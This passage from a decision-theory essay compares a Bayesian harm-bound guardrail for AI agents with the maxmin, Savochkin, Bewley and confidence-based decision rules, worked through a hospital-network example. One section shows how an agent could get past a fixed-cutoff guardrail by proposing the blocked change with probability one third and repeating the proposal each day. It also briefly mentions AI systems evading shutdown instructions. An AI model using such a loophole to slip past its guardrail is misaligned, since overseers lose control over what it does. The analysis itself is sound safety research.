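| 2 | 0.30 | 0.004 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.05 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.4 | −19 |

The posterior average is

$$0.6(0.001) + 0.3(0.004) + 0.07(0.05) + 0.03(0.4) = 0.0173$$

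which is just under 0.02, so a guardrail that averages would allow the change. Suppose that the plausibility cutoff κ is 0.05, which excludes model 4 and keeps the other three. The harm bound is then 0.05, and a guardrail that uses it would block the change. So would someone who follows the maxmin rule over the same three models, since allowing the change has a lowest expected utility of −1.5 and blocking it has 0.

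More than two thirds of the posterior average comes from model 4, which the harm bound leaves out. If κ were high enough to exclude model 3 as well, the harm bound would drop to 0.004, less than a quarter of the average. With C at 0.01, using the average would then block the change, while using the harm bound would allow it. The maximum is more cautious than the average only if the plausible set still contains the models that predict harm.

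Three separate models do not form a credal set, because they leave out the mixtures. Adding the mixtures makes no difference to the bound. If a mixture gives the models weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, its probability of harm is

$$0.001\,w_1 + 0.004\,w_2 + 0.05\,w_3 \le 0.05$$

because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The same reasoning applies to the lowest expected utility of any act. Halpern gives the general result, which is that two sets have the same lower expectations exactly when they become the same set once all mixtures and limits are added. Whatever one thinks of Levi's argument for convexity, then, a harm bound does not depend on it.

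One of the added mixtures is the Bayesian's own estimate. Rescaling the posterior weights of the first three models to sum to one gives a probability of harm of about 0.0055. Someone who follows the maxmin rule can accept this estimate as reasonable and will still choose as if the probability were 0.05.

### When blocking can do harm

The derivation of C assumed that blocking is a constant act worth 0. But the hospital's old settings might have a security hole that the new ones would close. Suppose there are two plausible models, which give these probabilities of harm:

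| | If allowed | If blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3% | 0% |
| Model 2 | 0% | 5% |
| Highest | 3% | 5% |

A guardrail with a 2 percent cutoff uses only the first column and blocks the change. The maxmin rule compares the lowest expected utility of each act. With the same stakes as before, allowing the change has an expected utility of −0.5 under model 1 and 1 under model 2. Blocking it has an expected utility of 0 under model 1 and −2.45 under model 2, since harm also has a utility of −49 when the change is blocked. The lowest values are −0.5 for allowing and −2.45 for blocking, so the maxmin rule allows the change.

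Applying the 2 percent cutoff to both acts would not help, because both would fail and the hospital has to do one or the other. A better repair is to let the cutoff depend on the danger of blocking. If $\bar{q}$ is the highest probability of harm from blocking, the maxmin rule allows the action when

$$\bar{p} \le \frac{b + \bar{q}L}{b+L}$$

With $\bar{q}$ at 5 percent, the cutoff rises from 2 percent to 6.9 percent, and the change passes. When blocking is harmless, $\bar{q}$ is 0 and the formula reduces to the original one.

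The maxmin rule may also do poorly here. If model 1 has a posterior probability of 0.9, the average probability of harm is 2.7 percent if the hospital allows the change and 0.5 percent if it doesn't. Blocking is better on average, even after counting the benefit of the new settings. The maxmin rule still allows the change, because it does not weight the models in the set by their probabilities, so a worst-case rule does not always favor inaction. The simple cutoff blocks the change, but only because it leaves out the danger of blocking.

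Bengio and colleagues do not model harm from blocking actions. In their simulation, an agent picks from ten actions, any of which may set off an explosion. If the guardrail rejects all ten, the episode ends without an explosion, and the agent loses the rewards it might have earned. This is a fair model of a system that people can safely switch off, but a poor one for a hospital network with a security hole, or for anything else where the danger grows while nobody acts.

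### A bound on the truth and a ranking of acts

Even when blocking is harmless and the two rules agree, they use the highest probability of harm for different purposes. The harm bound is a claim about the true probability of harm, and whether it is true doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The maxmin rule only ranks acts. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the set of distributions is the one that reproduces a person's preferences, and it need not contain the true distribution. They note that the set can also be interpreted as Wald did, as the distributions that might be generating the data, and the guardrail depends on that interpretation.

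The difference matters because attitudes can enlarge the set. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) connects the maxmin rule with a machine learning method that trains a model against the worst distribution in a chosen set. The paper points out that the size of the set reflects both how little a person knows and how much they dislike not knowing. Suppose two engineers have the same evidence about the hospital network, but the more anxious one has a larger set. The anxious engineer's highest probability of harm may be 20 percent and the other's 5 percent, but the higher figure is not evidence that the network is more dangerous.

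Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound on the probability of harm, which needs no plausible set but can be too loose to guide a decision. They multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then divide the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior weight. In the four-model example, the largest product is 0.012, from model 4. If δ is 5 percent and the true theory had a prior weight of one in a thousand, the bound is 240. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound is certain to hold but doesn't help in deciding about the network.

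The main result has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose all four models started with equal prior weights. With κ at 0.05, the theorem guarantees that the 5 percent bound holds with a probability of just under 80 percent. Raising that probability to 95 percent would require κ to be below 0.0125, which would put Model 4 back in the plausible set and raise the bound to 40 percent.

Raising an upper bound on risk can't make the bound less likely to hold. But when you choose between two acts, overestimating the danger of one can lead you to take the other, which may be worse. The bound's guarantee protects against underestimating the danger of the actions a guardrail allows. Whether the guardrail should block the other actions depends on the consequences of blocking them.

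### Options that fall too far below a default

The economist Andrei Savochkin (2014), in *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, proposes a rule that resembles a guardrail more closely than the maxmin rule does. The chooser has a default option $d$, a leading prior $p$, and a set $M$ of other distributions that might be right. The chooser first discards every option that some distribution in $M$ rates too far below the default, and then picks whichever remaining option has the highest expected utility under the leading prior:

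$$\max_f \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s q(s)\,u(f(s)) \ge k(q) \sum_s q(s)\,u(d(s)) \ \text{ for all } q \in M$$

The worst outcome has utility 0, and the tolerance $k(q)$ is between 0 and 1. If $k(q)$ is 0.95, the chooser can accept losing 5 percent of the default's expected utility if $q$ is right. Savochkin derives the rule from ten axioms.

To apply the rule to the four-model example, we add 49 to all the utilities, so that harm is worth 0, blocking 49 and harmless success 50. Suppose blocking is the default and $M$ contains the first three models. With $k = 1$, allowing the change passes the first stage only if $50(1-p) \ge 49$ under each of them, which again gives the cutoff of 0.02. The rule blocks the change because allowing it has an expected utility of only 47.5 under model 3. With $k = 0.96$, the required expected utility falls to about 47, so the change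 passes the first stage. If the leading prior is the full posterior, the change also passes the second stage, because allowing it has an expected utility of 49.135, compared with 49 for blocking.

The tolerance can also vary from one distribution to another. In one of Savochkin's examples, it gradually falls to zero as distributions get further from the leading prior. A varying tolerance gives the hospital an option between keeping a model and excluding it. For instance, the hospital could put model 4 back in the set with a tolerance of 0.6. Allowing the change is worth 30 under that model, which is above the required 29.4, so the change would still be allowed. A change with a much higher probability of harm under model 4 would not be.

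Savochkin's rule and the maxmin rule can disagree about options that survive the first stage. Suppose the agent has two possible changes, and consider only the first three models:

- Change A is worth 1 if it does no harm, and each model gives it a 0.001 probability of harm.
- Change B is worth 1.5 if it does no harm. Models 1 and 2 consider it harmless, and model 3 gives it a 0.018 probability of harm.

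A and B both pass a cutoff of 0.02. The maxmin rule selects A, whose lowest expected utility is 0.95 on the original scale, compared with 0.59 for B. Savochkin's rule selects B if the leading prior is the rescaled posterior, because B then has an expected utility of about 1.43. A guardrail paired with an ordinary agent works similarly. In Bengio and colleagues' simulation, the guardrail removes actions, and the agent tends to pick the remaining actions with the highest expected reward under its own posterior.

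This division of labor is common in finance. Savochkin points to banks that maximize profit subject to limits on what they would lose in a hypothetical crisis. In Savochkin's small model of an asset market, one of two investors follows the rule with a tolerance of 0.98. For an asset about as volatile as the American stock market, the extra return investors demand then rises from about 4 percent to about 7 percent. The effect disappears when the asset is extremely volatile, because holding only cash would give up too much of the possible gain, even on the pessimistic forecast. Savochkin reports that the maxmin rule does not produce this pattern.

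When $k$ is 1 for every distribution in the set, the chooser considers an option only if it scores at least as high as the default under all of them, much as in the economist Truman Bewley's rule for leaving the status quo. The choice then depends heavily on what the default is. Savochkin assumes that the default is always safe, and guardrails rely on the same assumption about blocking. That assumption fails in the example where the old settings may have a security hole. With the old settings as the default and $k = 1$, the rule rejects the change, because the new settings score 48.5 under model 1 and the old settings score 49. If the hospital had already installed the new settings and was deciding whether to go back, the new settings would be the default, and the rule would keep them, because they score 50 under model 2 and the old ones score 46.55. The maxmin rule chooses the new settings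 in both cases.

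## The axioms behind the maxmin rule

The examples so far apply the maxmin rule without giving a reason to follow it. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave one in a 1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1989. They listed six axioms about a person's preferences among acts and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if applying the maxmin rule to some set of distributions. Someone who finds all six axioms reasonable therefore has a reason to accept the rule.

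### The six axioms

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an act assigns each state a lottery with known probabilities, such as a 10 percent chance of harm, instead of a definite outcome. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced this setup in 1963. This setup suits a guardrail if each model counts as a state, because a model assigns every action a definite probability of harm. In the four-model example, the change to the hospital network is the act (0.001, 0.004, 0.05, 0.4). An action with the same probability of harm under all four models is a constant act.

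For any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture $\lambda f + (1-\lambda)g$ of two acts $f$ and $g$ gives, in each state, the lottery from $f$ with probability $\lambda$ and the lottery from $g$ otherwise. In the table below, $f \succsim g$ means that $f$ is at least as good as $g$, $f \succ g$ means that $f$ is better, and $f \sim g$ means that they are equally good. The last column restates each axiom for actions that differ in how likely they are to do harm.

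| Axiom | In symbols | For choices about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | $f \succsim g$ or $g \succsim f$; if $f \succsim g$ and $g \succsim h$, then $f \succsim h$ | You can rank any two actions, and your rankings never go in a circle. |
| Certainty independence | For any constant act $h$: $f \succ g$ exactly when $\lambda f + (1-\lambda)h \succ \lambda g + (1-\lambda)h$ | Mixing the same known risk into two actions does not change which is better. |
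| Continuity | If $f \succ g \succ h$, then $\lambda f + (1-\lambda)h \succ g$ and $g \succ \mu f + (1-\mu)h$ for some $\lambda$ and $\mu$ | No harm is so bad that you would refuse every chance of it, however small. |
| Monotonicity | If $f(s) \succsim g(s)$ in every state $s$, then $f \succsim g$ | An action that is no more dangerous under any model is at least as good. |
| Uncertainty aversion | If $f \sim g$, then $\lambda f + (1-\lambda)g \succsim f$ | Randomizing between two equally good actions is never worse than taking one of them. |
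| Non-degeneracy | $f \succ g$ for some $f$ and $g$ | You are not indifferent between all actions. |

Gilboa and Schmeidler call all of these axioms quite common except certainty independence and uncertainty aversion. Some people would still reject the common ones when the subject is harm. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops continuity so that no benefit from a task, however large, could justify an AI system evading an instruction to shut down. It also drops the requirement that people can rank any two options. Someone forced to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently each time, and an AI system learning from those choices would treat the inconsistencies as mistakes.

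Certainty independence is a weakened form of the independence axiom in ordinary expected utility theory, which lets $h$ be any act at all. To see why a cautious person might reject the full version, suppose there are two models and two actions, A and B:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Highest probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| A fair coin decides between A and B | 5% | 5% | 5% |

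With no evidence favoring either model, you might consider A and B equally good. If you mix each of them half and half with A, the first mixture is still A and the second is the coin toss. Full independence requires you to be indifferent between the two, but the coin toss has a known 5 percent chance of harm, while A's chance could be 10 percent. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) use an example of this form to argue that someone can violate full independence without embarrassment. They find it harder to excuse a violation that involves a constant act, because such an act adds the same thing under every model and cannot offset one action's weakness more than another's.

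Uncertainty aversion requires the coin toss to be at least as good as A. Someone who judges options by their highest probability of harm prefers the coin toss, since its highest is 5 percent and A's is 10. Someone who averages the models with equal weights gets 5 percent for all three options and is indifferent, which the axiom also allows. But an optimist who judges options by their lowest probability of harm violates the axiom, because that probability is zero for A and B and 5 percent for the coin toss.

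### From preferences to a set of distributions

The proof constructs the utilities and the set of distributions from the preferences, in four steps.

1. Among constant acts, certainty independence amounts to full independence, so John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about known lotteries applies. It gives each lottery a utility.
2. By continuity, every act is exactly as good as some constant act, and we can give it that constant act's utility as its value. By monotonicity, this value depends only on the list of utilities the act gives in the different states. Call the list $a$ and the value $I(a)$.
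3. Certainty independence implies that multiplying every utility in the list by a positive number multiplies the value by that number, and that adding a constant $c$ to every utility adds $c$ to the value. Uncertainty aversion implies that $I(a+b) \ge I(a) + I(b)$. If $a$ and $b$ have the same value, this follows directly, because an even mixture of the two must be at least as good as either. If they do not, one adds a constant to the worse list until they do.
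4. Take any list $b$. By step 3, the lists with a higher value than $b$ form a convex region, and $b$ lies on its edge. A line through $b$ (or a plane, if there are more than two states) therefore has the whole region on one side. Since more utility is never worse, the line's coefficients are not negative, and we can scale them to sum to one. They are then a probability distribution. Under this distribution the expected utility of $b$ equals $I(b)$, and the expected utility of any other list $a$ is at least $I(a)$.

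Collecting the distributions from step 4 for every list, and adding their mixtures and limits, gives a closed, convex set $\mathcal{P}$ with

$$I(a) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_s P(s)\,a_s$$

which is the maxmin rule. For someone who judges actions by the worst of two models, the line for action A puts all the weight on model 1, and the line for B puts it all on model 2. For someone who averages with fixed weights, every action gives the same line, so the set contains a single distribution.

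The preferences determine the utilities up to the choice of a zero and a unit. They also determine the set uniquely, unless the person is indifferent to everything. If two different closed, convex sets were possible, some act would have a different lowest expected utility under each. Some constant act would then rank above that act under one set and below it under the other, so at most one of the sets could match the person's preferences.

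But the theorem does not imply that any particular set is the right one. Its converse also holds, so the maxmin rule satisfies the axioms whichever closed, convex set one uses. In the hospital example, where harm is 49 times as bad as success is good and C is 0.02, different sets give these results:

| Set of distributions over the four models | Highest probability of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
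| Only the posterior | 0.0173 | Allow |
| Every distribution over models 1 to 3 | 0.05 | Block |
| Every distribution over all four models | 0.4 | Block |
| Only certainty that model 1 is true | 0.001 | Allow |

People who use any of these four sets, including those who use the posterior average, can satisfy all six axioms. The axioms alone therefore give no reason to prefer the harm bound to the average. They allow someone to strictly prefer the coin toss to either A or B, but do not require it. Anyone with this preference must have more than one distribution in the set. Theorists have weakened the axioms to obtain less extreme rules.

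### When the coin is tossed

Suppose C is 6 percent and an agent may propose A, B or a coin toss between them. A guardrail that uses the harm bound blocks A and B, because each could have a 10 percent chance of causing harm. If the agent proposes to toss the coin and do whichever action comes up, the bound is 5 percent and the guardrail allows it. If the agent tosses the coin first and then proposes the resulting action, the bound is 10 percent either way and the guardrail blocks it. Without the guardrail, the chance of harm calculated before the toss would be the same in both cases.

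Howard Raiffa used this kind of coin toss to argue against Ellsberg in 1961. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) gives a version in which one urn holds 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on white wins 49 percent of the time. Instead, you could toss a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whichever color is drawn from the second urn, the coin has an even chance of matching it, so if you can do this, you win with probability 50 percent, which is better than betting on white.

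Raiffa meant this as an objection to ambiguity aversion, but people who follow the maxmin rule can agree with the arithmetic. If someone offers them the coin bet, they prefer it to white, as uncertainty aversion suggests. They can reasonably choose white only if the coin bet is unavailable or they could not stick to it. Sticking to it may be hard because, after the coin lands heads, an ambiguity-averse person faces a bet on green with unknown odds and would rather toss again or go back to white.

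Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, adds that Raiffa takes one way of evaluating the toss for granted. You can consider each color of ball in turn and find an even chance of winning every time. Or you can consider heads and tails in turn and find an ambiguous bet both times. Saito thinks both are legitimate and gives a person a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for how far they believe that randomizing removes the uncertainty. Applied to A and B, this makes the coin toss as bad as a known probability of harm of

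$$\delta \times 5\% + (1-\delta) \times 10\%$$

Someone with $\delta = 1$ evaluates the toss as Raiffa does, and someone with $\delta = 0$ thinks it accomplishes nothing.

Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people find Raiffa's argument convincing. Each participant made one choice for a prize. Some could bet only on white, green or yellow, while others could also choose the coin bet. A third party tossed the coin after the draw from the urns. Before choosing, some participants watched a video explaining the argument. Others watched both that video and a matching one, which explained that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. The table shows how many bet on white.

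| Options | No video | Raiffa's reasoning | Both videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, green or yellow | 45% of 58 | 27% of 44 | 58% of 60 |
| The same, plus the coin bet | 37% of 54 | 29% of 48 | 23% of 56 |

After both videos, far fewer people bet on white when the coin bet was available, as theories of ambiguity aversion predict. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that these theories appeal to more people on reflection than expected utility does. The evidence for this is not very strong. They decided to compare the two rows only after seeing the data, and people who saw only Raiffa's reasoning tended to move away from white even when they had to imagine the coin. Staying with white seems to have depended on also hearing the opposite view of the toss. The 23 percent who chose white over an available coin bet after hearing both explanations violated both expected utility and the maxmin rule.

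Randomization can also hide ambiguity aversion in experiments. Many experimenters ask several questions and pay for one picked at random, and this draw can serve as the coin. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found that about half of their ambiguity-averse participants treated all the questions as one problem, which lets people hedge across questions and look indifferent to ambiguity when they are not.

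Whether a coin toss protects anyone depends on when the unknown facts are settled. In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Ke and Zhang (2020) propose a model in which the chooser believes that nature settles part of the uncertainty before the choice and the rest afterwards. Randomizing protects against the part already settled, because that part cannot depend on how the coin lands. When A and B are two changes to the hospital's network and the danger comes from aging hardware, the coin reduces the highest probability of harm from 10 percent to 5 percent. The probability stays at 10 percent if the danger comes from an attacker who can see which change the hospital made, because the attacker can respond to the toss.

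An early toss may even be a disadvantage. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, imagine someone who might bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing and knows little about either city. If a coin decides between the bets beforehand, this person still ends up with an ambiguous bet, but has to think about both cities. In their model, people can narrow the set of distributions through mental effort, but they do this less efficiently when several unknowns matter. Similarly, the hospital's engineers can investigate A's danger thoroughly if they know that the change will be A, but they have to divide their time between A and B if a coin will decide later.

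Checking proposals before the toss also creates a loophole in a guardrail with a fixed cutoff. In the three-model version of the hospital example, the harm bound for the change is 5 percent and the cutoff C is 2 percent, so the guardrail blocks the change. If the agent instead proposes to make the change with probability one third and otherwise leave the network alone, the harm bound falls to about 1.7 percent and the proposal passes. An agent that repeats this proposal every day will almost certainly make the change before long.

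This violates certainty independence, because blocking is a constant act here and mixing it into both options should not affect which is better. The maxmin rule itself avoids the problem because the mixture reduces the benefit along with the harm. The lowest expected utility is −1.5 for making the change and −0.5 for a one-third chance of making it, both worse than the 0 from blocking. A designer who wants to keep a fixed cutoff could prevent randomizing from bypassing the check by running the check afterward, but this would also block the coin toss between A and B, which is a hedge if the facts are already settled.

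### Hedging without a coin

The difficulty about timing arises because Gilboa and Schmeidler's mixtures are lotteries. Savage's acts give outcomes rather than lotteries over outcomes. In *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000) derive the maxmin rule for such acts from seven axioms. To restate certainty independence and uncertainty aversion without lotteries, they need another way to identify an outcome whose utility is halfway between those of two others.

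They find it by comparing trade-offs. Suppose you are indifferent between these two bets on tomorrow's weather:

- $10 if it rains and $100 if it stays dry
- $5 if it rains and $108 if it stays dry

You would then give up the same $5 on a rainy day to go from $100 to $108 on a dry one. If you would also give it up to go from $108 to $117, then $108 is halfway between $100 and $117 in utility. Their version of uncertainty aversion applies to an act whose outcome in every state lies the same fraction of the way, in utility, from one act's outcome to another's. Such an act must be at least as good as the worse of the other two. This definition doesn't involve a toss, so the timing of a toss doesn't matter.

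The hospital could hedge in this way by making change A on half of its servers and change B on the other half. Suppose that under model 1, A has a 10 percent chance of taking down every server it is applied to and B is harmless, and that under model 2 the risks are reversed. Dividing the servers then leaves a 10 percent chance of losing half of them under either model, whereas making the same change on all of them could mean a 10 percent chance of losing them all. If the loss is proportional to the number of servers that go down, dividing them halves the worst expected loss.

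Bengio and colleagues' guardrail counts harm as all or nothing, so it may not reflect the improvement. If losing half of the servers counts as harm, the harm bound is 10 percent with or without the division. With equal weights on the models, the division even raises the posterior average from 5 percent to 10. The hedging argument therefore supports a worst-case rule more naturally when harm comes in degrees than when an action can only pass or fail.

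### When the distributions disagree

Another way to arrive at the maxmin rule starts by dropping the requirement that a person can rank any two acts. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002) keeps the other main axioms of expected utility, including full independence. The result is a set of distributions and a unanimity rule, under which one act is better than another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. If the ranking of two acts differs across distributions, neither act is better, and they are not equally good either.

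Bewley wanted to explain, among other things, why people seldom bet with each other. In the standard theory, two people who have the same goals and information but choose differently must have different probabilities, so they should be willing to bet on who is right. Under the unanimity rule, they bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it is above the other person's highest, so there may be no bet that both would accept.

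The unanimity rule often doesn't settle what to do, so Bewley adds an assumption called inertia, which is that people stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution. Bewley says that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality", though it is consistent with it. Someone who cannot compare two options could just as rationally take the new one. In defense of inertia, Bewley suggests that nobody can plan for everything and that sticking to a plan makes life simpler. But Bewley gives an example in which a person ignores the small chance that someone will later offer them insurance, and does worse under every distribution than if they had planned for it.

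In the hospital network example, allowing the change has an expected utility of 0.95, 0.80 and −1.5 under models 1, 2 and 3, and blocking it has an expected utility of 0. Allowing is better under the first two models and worse under the third, so the rule ranks neither option above the other. If blocking is the status quo, the hospital therefore blocks the change. In general, when blocking is the status quo, an action goes ahead only if its probability of harm is below C under every model. This is the same condition as the harm cutoff, except when the highest probability is exactly C.

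Now suppose that allowing is the status quo, perhaps because the agent is already using the new settings and the guardrail can only interrupt it. The hospital then intervenes only if every model gives a probability of harm above C. Let $\bar p$ be the highest probability of harm and $\underline p$ the lowest. The two conditions are

$$\text{start only if } \bar p < C \qquad\qquad \text{stop only if } \underline p > C$$

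The new settings stay because the probability of harm is below 2 percent under models 1 and 2, and they would stay even if it were 90 percent under model 3. The set of models, the utilities and the rule for comparing acts have not changed. When the models disagree, the choice of status quo determines the outcome, so the hospital may either follow the most alarming model or ignore it.

Staying with a default is cautious only when the default is safe, so inertia can also keep people from protecting themselves. Bewley points out that someone who follows the maxmin rule would very likely buy insurance against a loss they already face. Someone who follows the unanimity rule with inertia may decline, because under one of the probability distributions they consider, the loss is too unlikely to justify the premium.

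### Defaulting to certainty

Gilboa and colleagues connect the unanimity rule with the maxmin rule by giving one person two rankings of acts. The first follows the unanimity rule and contains only the preferences that the person could convince others are right, so it is often incomplete. But people have to make decisions even when they cannot prove which choice is right, so the second ranking is complete. It contains preferences that others could not convince the person are wrong. Gilboa and colleagues call the first standard objective rationality and the second subjective rationality.

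Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires that if $f$ is provably at least as good as $g$, the person also ranks it at least as high when deciding. Default to certainty requires the person to strictly prefer a constant act $f$ to $g$ unless $g$ is provably at least as good as $f$. Caution is slightly weaker. When $g$ is not provably at least as good as the constant act $f$, it requires only that the person rank $f$ at least as high as $g$.

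If the complete ranking is also transitive and continuous, it must follow the maxmin rule, with the same distributions and utilities as the unanimity rule. To see why, take any act $g$ and a constant act $k$ that the person considers exactly as good as $g$.

- If some distribution gave $g$ a lower expected utility than $k$, then $g$ would not be provably as good as $k$, and default to certainty would make the person strictly prefer $k$. But the two are equally good, so the value of $k$ cannot be above the lowest expected utility of $g$.
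- If the value of $k$ were below that lowest expected utility, there would be a slightly better constant act that $g$ still matched under every distribution. By consistency, $g$ would be at least as good as this better act, and so strictly better than $k$, which is again impossible.

The value of $g$ must therefore equal its lowest expected utility. The complete ranking does not need uncertainty aversion or certainty independence as separate axioms. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (Faro and Lefort, 2019) extends the result to beliefs that change with new information.

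This derivation shows more clearly than the six axioms that the caution comes from default to certainty, which makes disagreement between the models a reason to block the change. The set of distributions is fixed beforehand as those one can defend to others, and consistency leaves the choice about the network open. Rescaling the posterior weights of models 1 to 3 and averaging gives the change an expected utility of about 0.73, so someone who averages allows it. They also satisfy consistency, because they never go against a ranking that holds under every model.

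Gilboa and colleagues consider caution a much more demanding assumption than consistency and the source of the maxmin rule's extreme character. Without caution, a person whose complete ranking meets the maxmin axioms could use any closed, convex subset of the original set, even a single distribution. Caution applies only when there is no proof, so it can't be justified by the idea that rational people must not ignore proof. Its appeal must have another source, such as a special responsibility to avoid harm that one could have ruled out.

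Caution also favors known risks, which need not mean inaction. Suppose the new settings have a well-established 3 percent chance of causing harm. The old ones are harmless under one model but have a 5 percent chance of causing harm under the other, because of a possible security hole. With the same stakes as before, the options compare as follows:

| | Expected utility under model 1 | Expected utility under model 2 |
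|---|---|---|
| Allow the change | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Block the change | 0 | −2.45 |

Allowing the change is now the constant act, and the models disagree about blocking it, so caution and the maxmin rule favor allowing it. Bewley's rule with blocking as the status quo favors keeping the old settings, as does a 2 percent harm cutoff. These approaches agreed in the earlier examples only because those examples assumed that the consequences of blocking were known. A designer who appeals to caution to justify blocking an action has to show that the consequences of blocking it are known.

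A guardrail could also refer disagreements between models to a person instead of resolving them. In the games that Benavoli and colleagues study, an AI system can defer to a human instead of acting or doing nothing. This is useful if the person has information that the models lack. If the person cannot resolve the disagreement either, they need their own default, and something still has to happen to the network while they decide.

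Gilboa and colleagues add that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective too, like the choice of a significance level in a statistical test. Choosing the plausibility cutoff κ requires the same kind of judgment. If caution is the default and a designer lowers κ far enough to readmit model 4, that model can block the change by itself, even though its posterior probability is 3 percent.

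## How the set of plausible models is chosen

In the hospital example, the harm bound is 40 percent if the set includes model 4 and 5 percent if it doesn't. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow both sets, so anyone who defends either bound needs another way to choose the set. Theorists have tried to derive the set from people's preferences, the information they have, how confident they are, how well each model predicted the data, and posterior probabilities.

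### Preferences

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from a person's preferences. To find an engineer's set, you could describe an action that is certain to do harm if model 4 is true and is harmless otherwise, and ask the engineer what known probability of that harm would be equally bad. If the engineer says 10 percent, that is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to model 4. Answers about enough different actions would determine the whole set.

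This method describes people who already have preferences, so it can't help someone design a guardrail, which has none until the designer chooses a set of models. The designer could copy the engineer's set, but that set may be large partly because the engineer is anxious, not because evidence is lacking.

Preferences can also reveal a set of plausible priors even if the person seems to have only one. In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, Suleymanov (2018) imagines an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. A person is at first indifferent between bets on the three colors, as if each had a probability of one third. After learning that the drawn ball is not green, the person prefers blue to red, although updating those probabilities by Bayes' rule would give each one half. In Suleymanov's model, this person has a benchmark prior of one third for each color and a set of plausible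 priors, which all give red one third but differ on blue and green. The person responds to the news by switching to the plausible prior that made it most likely, which gives green a probability of zero and blue two thirds.

A Bayesian can reply that the news suggests there are more blue balls than green ones, but that the ordinary calculation already accounts for this and still gives one half. So the change in preference reveals that the person uses a set of models, but it doesn't show that doing so is reasonable.

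### Given information

Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, object that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory leaves out the information a person has, even though that information motivates the theory. The six axioms don't imply that someone facing Ellsberg's urn should consider every mixture that fits the experimenter's description, although this seems natural.

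Gajdos and colleagues therefore let people compare pairs, each made up of an act and a set $P$ of distributions that they know to contain the true one. Axioms much like the original six imply that the person applies the maxmin rule to some selected set, which may depend on $P$. Two more axioms connect the selected set to the information:

- If $P$ contains a single distribution, the person uses it to calculate the chances of each outcome.
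- If one act is at least as good as another under each distribution in $P$ taken alone, it is at least as good when the person knows only $P$.

The selected set must then lie inside $P$. It can be as small as one distribution, which gives ordinary expected utility, or as large as $P$. With a further axiom, one person is more averse to imprecise information than another exactly when the first person's selected set always contains the second's. This separates evidence from attitude, so two engineers with the same information but different aversion to imprecision have the same $P$ and different selected sets.

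Still more axioms imply that people shrink $P$ toward its center by a fixed proportion:

$$\text{selected set} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\{s(P)\} + \varepsilon P$$

Here $s(P)$ is the Steiner point, a kind of geometric center, and $\varepsilon$ measures aversion to imprecision. In the three-color urn, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone with $\varepsilon = 1/2$ considers only values from 1/6 to 1/2 and still makes the usual Ellsberg choices.

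Suppose the hospital knows only that one of its four models is true. $P$ then contains every distribution over the models, and its center gives each a weight of one quarter. Even someone with no aversion to imprecision would put the probability of harm at about 11 percent, because the posterior weights are not part of the information. If they were, $P$ would contain only the posterior, and the person would have to use the posterior average of 1.7 percent. The guardrail needs an intermediate case, in which the data can rule out a model but not determine the weights of the remaining ones. Gajdos and colleagues offer no theory of how the information in $P$ arises, so they leave this problem to whoever supplies $P$.

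### Confidence and stakes

The philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed a more graded approach earlier. *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982) gives each distribution a degree of epistemic reliability, which reflects how well the person's information supports it. The person keeps the distributions that are reliable enough and applies the maxmin rule to them.

Chateauneuf and Faro (2009), in *Ambiguity through confidence functions*, derive a related rule from axioms. It keeps the distributions whose confidence $c(P)$ reaches a threshold $c_0$, and also lets differences in confidence count among those it keeps:

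$$\min_{P:\ c(P)\ge c_0}\ \frac{1}{c(P)} \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Dividing by a low confidence raises an expected utility, so a pessimistic distribution that the person barely trusts is less likely to determine the minimum. In the hospital example, suppose harm has a utility of 0, blocking 49 and harmless success 50, and the person has full confidence in models 1 and 2. Allowing the change has an expected utility of 30 under model 4, but a confidence of 0.5 raises this to 60, which is above the 49 for blocking. Model 4 is enough to block the change only if its confidence is above 30/49, or about 0.61. Model 3, under which allowing is worth 47.5, needs a confidence above about 0.97. These confidence levels play the same role as the tolerances in Savochkin's rule, and someone still has to supply them.

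The decision theorist Brian Hill uses only the order of confidence levels, not their numerical values. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) represents a person's beliefs by a confidence ranking, which is a nested family of sets of probability distributions. The larger the set throughout which a statement about probabilities holds, the more confident the person is in that statement. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill, 2019) compares this to a scientific community with leading scientists at the center, then all full professors, then all active researchers. A claim deserves more confidence if everyone in the community agrees on it than if only the leading scientists do.

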